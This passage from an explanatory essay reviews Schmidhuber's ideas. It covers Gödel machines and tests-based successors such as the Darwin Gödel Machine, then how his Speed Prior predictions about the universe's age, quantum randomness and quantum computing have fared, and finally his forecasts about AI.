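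For the general case, *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite all of its own software. It starts with any ordinary problem solver and runs a proof searcher alongside it. The searcher looks for a replacement program and a proof that switching to it will give higher expected utility than continuing the search. It begins as a form of Levin search and may later use OOPS. The proof has to account for better replacements that the search might find later, so Schmidhuber calls every such switch globally optimal. The optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, and the designer has to supply axioms for the hardware, the environment and the utility function. The machine must ignore any improvement that it cannot prove.

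Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, identified an obstacle for such designs. The natural way for a machine to approve a successor that also acts on proofs is to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. But by Löb's theorem, a consistent proof system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" only for statements that it can already prove. It therefore cannot prove in general that what a successor proves using the same system is true.

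Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, argued that a Gödel machine would run into this obstacle even when considering a slight change to its proof searcher. Schmidhuber's example of an easy improvement, doubling the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher, seems to be such a change. A machine can trust a successor that uses weaker axioms, but with seven levels of weaker axioms it can justify only seven rewrites. Adding an axiom of trust makes the system inconsistent. It would also let an agent that has to press a button at some point put it off forever, on the grounds that its later self will press it.

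Partial solutions exist, including one that permits an unlimited series of rewrites for certain kinds of goals. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and they sketch some positive results for agents that maximise expected utility. The objection is therefore stronger against the Gödel machine's demand for proof than against self-improvement in general.

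### Testing instead of proof

According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), there was no feasible version of the Gödel machine until powerful language models became available. The versions that followed do not use proofs. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that in practice most changes cannot be proved beneficial, and test them instead.

Their system begins with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to edit software. In each round, the system chooses an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent examines records of its own test results, proposes an improvement and edits its own code to make it. The new version then attempts a set of programming tasks. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

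After 80 rounds, the best agent scored 50.0 per cent on a subset of SWE-bench, a test based on fixing real software, up from 20.0 per cent at the start. On the full Polyglot test, which covers several programming languages, the best score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. When Zhang and colleagues always used the original agent to make the changes, progress soon tapered off, which suggests that improved agents were also better at improving agents. The changes also helped with a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with which the best SWE-bench agent scored 59.5 per cent and the original agent 19.0 per cent.

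Two versions in the lineage of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their parents. A Gödel machine could have made such a change only with a proof that it would help later. The system can take this risk because its archive keeps the older agents. Higher test scores still don't guarantee better performance elsewhere.

The Darwin Gödel Machine tried only 80 new agents in about two weeks, at considerable cost, whereas OOPS tested 94 billion prefixes, most of them very short, in four days on one PC. It needed so few because it uses a language model trained on a lot of human code, which proposes changes that are far more likely to work than random combinations of instructions. In Schmidhuber's terms, it starts with a much better bias, but it lacks his bound on the search time.

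The Darwin Gödel Machine also changes less of itself than a Gödel machine could, since its language model and its rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive stay fixed. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* reports that two related systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, also make the procedure for modifying the agent editable. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that another, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, guides its search by the combined productivity of an agent and its descendants. This is closer to Schmidhuber's switch condition, which also values a rewrite for the later improvements it makes possible, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine relies on an estimate where he required a proof.

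## What did the chapter predict about physics and AI, and how have the predictions fared?

The most ambitious program search Schmidhuber has in mind is for the program that computes the universe. In a later lecture, Serious Science's *Speed Prior*, he calls finding it the most important goal of physics. The chapter proposes no specific program, but it makes four predictions about a universe that runs on one.

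### From Zuse's thesis to the Speed Prior

Physicists already rely on simplicity to choose theories, and Schmidhuber thinks they should measure it. In his example, nobody can currently check whether apples fall on planets in other galaxies, but everyone believes they do, because one law for all apples is simpler than a separate law for each galaxy.

He then adopts Konrad Zuse's thesis, proposed in the 1960s, that a deterministic program is computing the universe. The computer might be a cellular automaton, a grid of cells in which each cell repeatedly updates its state based on its neighbours' states. Schmidhuber argues that quantum physics provides no evidence against Zuse's thesis, and cites the physicist Gerard 't Hooft, who had proposed a deterministic theory underlying quantum gravity.

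Since nobody knows which program computes our universe, Schmidhuber suggests running them all. The first program gets every second step of the computer's time, the second gets every second step of what remains, and so on, so program number k gets one step in 2^k. If program number 20 computes our universe, this schedule slows it down by a factor of about a million, however long the universe lasts, but its inhabitants wouldn't notice. The schedule needs only a very short program, whereas a program for one particular universe may be very long, so Schmidhuber considers the schedule the simplest theory of everything.

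A theory that includes every computable universe predicts little on its own, because some of these universes look like ours until tomorrow and then become disordered. Schmidhuber therefore needs a prior over them, and he assumes that our universe's history is sampled from the Speed Prior, S, which gives higher probability to histories that short, fast programs can compute. In his 2000 paper, he justifies this by imagining a "Great Programmer" who computes all universes as efficiently as possible but has limited resources, so computations that need more resources are less likely to happen. The lecture adds an analogy with the files on one's own computer, most of which took microseconds to compute and very few of which took days. This is the weakest step in the argument, because the files reflect how people use computers, and nobody knows whether anything similar holds for whatever might compute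 a universe.

### The age of the universe

The first prediction is that the universe has at most a 2^(-n) chance of lasting 2^n times as long as it has so far. Since the universe is about 13.8 billion years old, this would give it at most a 50 per cent chance of reaching 27.6 billion years, and at most about one chance in a thousand of reaching 14 trillion.

S divides each program's weight by its running time. If computing a history 2^n times as long takes 2^n times as many steps, the same program's weight for the longer history is 2^(-n) times its weight for the history so far. That ratio is the probability that the universe lasts that long.

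The chapter's postulate alone does not imply this prediction. It only puts an upper limit, proportional to 1/t, on the total probability of everything that takes more than t steps. Suppose a prior gives a probability of 1/1,000 to histories of exactly 1,000 steps, and the rest to histories of a single step. This prior respects the limit, with 1 as the constant, but any history that continues past its first step is certain to reach its thousandth, while the prediction would give it a chance of one in a thousand. In the 2000 paper, Schmidhuber had postulated that the total is inversely proportional to t. This equality implies the prediction, because the total for 2^n × t steps is 2^(-n) times the total for t steps. The prediction still follows in the chapter because the chapter assumes S itself, but someone who accepts only its postulate could expect the universe to grow much older.

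The derivation also treats steps of computation as if they were years. Schmidhuber pointed out in 2000 that the prediction fails if the early universe was much harder to compute than the later one, because many more years might then take little extra computation. If each new year takes more computation than the last, a long future is even less likely.

Schmidhuber conceded that this prediction "obviously is not verifiable". We would learn almost nothing from surviving another million years, which is less than a hundredth of one per cent of the universe's present age. He also cited the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, who in 1993 had obtained the same probabilities by assuming only that we are not observing the universe at a special time. Even if the universe ended early, that would therefore not show that the Speed Prior was the reason.

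### Is quantum randomness only apparent?

According to standard quantum mechanics, nothing determines exactly when a particular neutron will decay. Schmidhuber predicts that a fast pseudorandom generator determines this. Because S penalises length twice, it gives a typical random record of n bits a weight of at most about 2^(-2n). Even all 2^n possible records together would get only about 2^(-n). A short, fast generator keeps much more weight as n grows.

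Finding the generator could be hard. The second billion bits of π look random, although a very short program prints them. Physicists may also see only fragments of the output. Schmidhuber gives the example of the sequence from 1 to 100, which is obvious when complete but hard to recognise from 7, 19, 54 and 57. He admits that the prediction can be verified but not necessarily falsified within any period fixed in advance. He suggests that evidence may be lacking mainly because so few people have looked for it.

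Experiments with entangled particles restrict what the generator could be like. In a Bell test, two distant devices each receive an input of 0 or 1 and produce an output of 0 or 1. They win a round if their outputs match, except when both inputs are 1, when the outputs must differ. If neither device has any information about the other's input, they win at most 75 per cent of rounds on average, whatever programs they share. Quantum mechanics allows about 85 per cent.

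In 2015, groups in Delft, Vienna and Boulder closed the main loopholes in such tests. Their devices were too far apart for light to carry one device's question to the other before it answered, and lost particles could not explain the results. The Delft devices won 196 of 245 rounds, or 80 per cent. These experiments count strongly against a generator that works locally, with a copy in each particle, provided the questions are independent of the devices' programs.

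The experiments do not contradict Schmidhuber's prediction, because he expected a "nonlocal" regularity. In a nonlocal model, such as Bohmian mechanics, the result at one device can depend on the measurement chosen at the other. Normally this influence is hidden, so nobody can use it to send a message. In *Non-signaling deterministic models for non-local correlations have to be uncomputable* (2016), Bendersky, Senno and colleagues proved that if the model is computable, the influence can be used to send a message.

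They suppose that a program computes the answers from both questions and the round number. Two experimenters, Alice and Bob, can learn a program that predicts the answers by comparing records and discarding every candidate that doesn't fit. Alice then picks rounds in which her answer depends on Bob's question, so she can read his question from her answer. This lets Bob use his questions to send her a message faster than light. The method requires an upper bound on the program's running time. This is awkward for Schmidhuber because he predicts that the generator is fast, which would meet that requirement. *Impossibility of memory in hidden-signaling models for quantum correlations* (2020) extends the case against hidden signalling to devices with memory, whether computable or not.

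Schmidhuber could accept that faster-than-light messages are possible in principle and say that the generator is too hard to learn in practice. Alternatively, he could deny that the questions are independent of the particles, a position that physicists call superdeterminism and that 't Hooft has defended. If one program computes everything, it also computes the experimenters' choices. *Algorithmic Pseudorandomness in Quantum Setups* (2014) shows that if either experimenter chooses questions by a computable rule, an eavesdropper can build deterministic devices that appear nonlocal but are not. Under Zuse's thesis every rule is computable, so no choice of questions could rule out such devices.

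However, the particles would have to be coordinated with the experimenters' choice of measurements, whether that choice came from dice, starlight or the digits of π. Zuse's thesis permits such coordination but gives no reason to expect it. The prediction therefore survives only if the generator permits faster-than-light signals in principle or coordinates the particles with the experimenters.

### Will large quantum computers work?

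The third prediction is that large-scale quantum computation "will not work well". Describing the state of n qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits, generally takes 2^n numbers, or about 10^90 for 300 qubits. As far as anyone knows, an ordinary computer needs exponentially many steps to simulate a general quantum computation, so the program behind the universe would need them too. Histories with large working quantum computers are therefore very unlikely under S. Schmidhuber does not specify a number of qubits, an error rate or a date.

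In the lecture, he repeats the prediction for universal machines that could break cryptographic codes. But he says that some simulations of quantum systems may work nicely, as may adiabatic machines, which slowly change a physical system until its state encodes the answer. This exemption is hard to derive from the argument about resources, because a sufficiently general adiabatic machine, or a machine that simulates arbitrary quantum systems, can run any quantum algorithm with only a polynomial slowdown.

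The main practical obstacle has been noise. Engineers deal with it by spreading one logical qubit over many physical ones and repeatedly correcting the errors. This helps only if the physical error rate is below a threshold. Otherwise, the extra qubits introduce more errors than the correction removes. *Practical Error Suppression and Mitigation for Reliable Quantum Computing* (2026) summarises how Google crossed the threshold. Its largest logical qubit used 101 physical qubits and had an error rate of 0.143 per cent per cycle. The rate fell by a factor of 2.14 with each increase in the size of the code. If this trend continued, an error rate of 10^-10 would require about 5,200 physical qubits for each logical one.

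Quantinuum's Helios, which has 98 trapped-ion qubits, has produced lower error rates. *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions* (2026) reports an error rate of 4.6 × 10^-5 per logical qubit per cycle. In *Below-threshold execution of fault-tolerant ripple-carry addition*, Nelson, Landahl and Baczewski (2026) used encoding on the same machine to cut the failure rate of one-bit addition from 3.5 × 10^-3 to about 6 × 10^-5, though they based the second figure on a single failure after filtering out bursts of errors. Encoding also helped with two- and three-bit numbers, but not quite with four or five bits. In November 2026, Hughes reported in *A new record in quantum error correction* that Helios had reached a record low failure rate of 0.0005 per cent, or one in 200,000.

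However, storing qubits reliably is only indirect evidence against Schmidhuber's prediction. Error correction relies mainly on Clifford gates, which an ordinary computer can simulate efficiently, so S hardly lowers the probability of a universe in which error correction works. Other operations, such as T gates, make simulation take far more computation. A reliable computation with many T gates that no ordinary computer could simulate efficiently would be a better test.

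IBM (2026) announced in July that it and the University of Chicago had passed such a test. Rojas (2026) reports in *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes* that their computation used 70 logical qubits and 468 T gates and took 15 minutes. By November, *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments* (2026) had reproduced two experiments of this kind on eight graphics processors, with better quality and in similar or less time. One of them had 70 qubits and may have been the IBM run. Half of its output bits were equivalent to coin tosses, and the other half came from a state that fitted into the memory of two processors. The checks used to verify the result also restrict where T gates can go, which helps make this classical simulation possible.

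Factoring a large number on a quantum computer would be a clearer refutation. Anyone can check the answer by multiplying the factors, and nobody has published a fast classical method. Troyer, Nayak and Martinis (2026), in *Scalable logical qubits*, estimate that code-breaking needs more than 1,000 logical qubits with error rates of 10^-15 or lower, and that the simplest useful applications need at least 100 with error rates around 10^-10. They add that the machine must correct errors throughout the computation. Discarding runs with errors does not scale, because almost every long run contains an error.

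By these standards the prediction stands for now, since even the record failure rate on Helios is about 50,000 times too high for the simplest applications. But the gap is narrowing, both in theory and in the laboratory. *CUDA-Q Logical* (2026) cites one estimate that 100,000 physical qubits could break RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption, and another that as few as 10,000 atoms could run Shor's algorithm, the quantum method for factoring. If nature had a limit of the kind Schmidhuber expects, larger machines should eventually show errors that known sources of noise don't explain and error-correcting codes can't fix. On machines with about 100 qubits, researchers have found that larger codes reduce errors, roughly as the theory of error correction predicts.

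### Algorithms that need true randomness

Schmidhuber's fourth prediction is that any probabilistic algorithm relying on truly random inputs from the environment "will not scale well in practice". If physical noise comes from a pseudorandom generator, long inputs contain a pattern, and an algorithm that needs patternless input should eventually go wrong.

Such failures occur with artificial random-number generators. In 1992 the physicists Alan Ferrenberg, David Landau and Joanna Wong found that a well-regarded generator gave wrong results in simulations of a magnet, because subtle correlations between its numbers interfered with the method. If the same simulation went wrong with numbers from radioactive decay, and physicists could rule out a faulty detector, that would support Schmidhuber's prediction.

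Success is much harder to interpret. Programmers use pseudorandom numbers for simulations and for testing whether large numbers are prime, and these programs usually work. If a program also works with physical noise, the noise may be random, or it may come from a good enough generator. In either case, Schmidhuber can say that the program never depended on true randomness. Many theorists believe that no efficient algorithm does, because they expect that some generators produce numbers that work as well as random ones in all such algorithms. If so, the prediction applies to no practical program, and the search for patterns in decay data remains the only real test.

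### The forecasts about AI

The chapter ends with a forecast that Schmidhuber calls naive, speculative and "driven by wishful thinking". He lists the great moments in computing as the first mechanical calculator (1623), Charles Babbage's programmable computer (1830s), the work of Gödel, Turing and Zuse (1931 to 1941) and the World Wide Web (1990). These are roughly 200, 100 and 50 years apart. If the intervals keep halving, the next breakthrough comes in 2015 and all later ones come before an "Omega point" around 2040, because 25 + 12.5 + 6.25 and so on add up to 50.

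Schmidhuber soon gave a good reason to distrust the pattern. People may devote equal amounts of memory to ever longer periods of the past, so that important events always seem to be speeding up. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), he imagines a historian in 1525 who dates Western printing to around 1444, the rediscovery of America to 48 years later and the Reformation to another 24 years after that, and who expects history to converge around 1540. Schmidhuber, who was born in 1963, also admits that he would like to witness the Omega point.

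Schmidhuber was confident that any upheaval in 2015 would involve universal learning algorithms and an optimal search through programs. He contrasted this search with feedforward neural networks, which turn each input into an output without keeping a memory. The upheaval of the 2010s came instead from trained neural networks. His own recurrent design, long short-term memory, was prominent in speech recognition and translation around 2015. Transformers, the feedforward networks behind large language models, then largely replaced it. They process a window of earlier text. In his anniversary essay, Schmidhuber had argued that such windows fail when something relevant lies outside them, and that large windows need too many parameters. Transformers largely avoid needing more parameters for larger windows by using the same weights at every position.

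By late 2026, language models write software, work for long periods as agents and prove new theorems. This fits another of the essay's forecasts much better, that non-universal but "rather general" problem solvers would surpass most people in many commercially interesting fields by 2031.

Defenders of the chapter can reply that language models are approximate universal predictors. Training minimises their log loss, the same quantity that Solomonoff's prior keeps close to the minimum, and a predictor with a low log loss can compress data well. In 2023, Grégoire Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that a model trained mainly on text compressed images better than PNG and speech better than FLAC, not counting the model's own size. A model that writes out intermediate steps and reads them back can also carry out something like a program. This supports Schmidhuber's view that general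 prediction is a good foundation for AI. But the models learn by gradually adjusting the weights of a large network, the kind of heuristic he expected theory to replace, and they have no loss bound like Solomonoff's.
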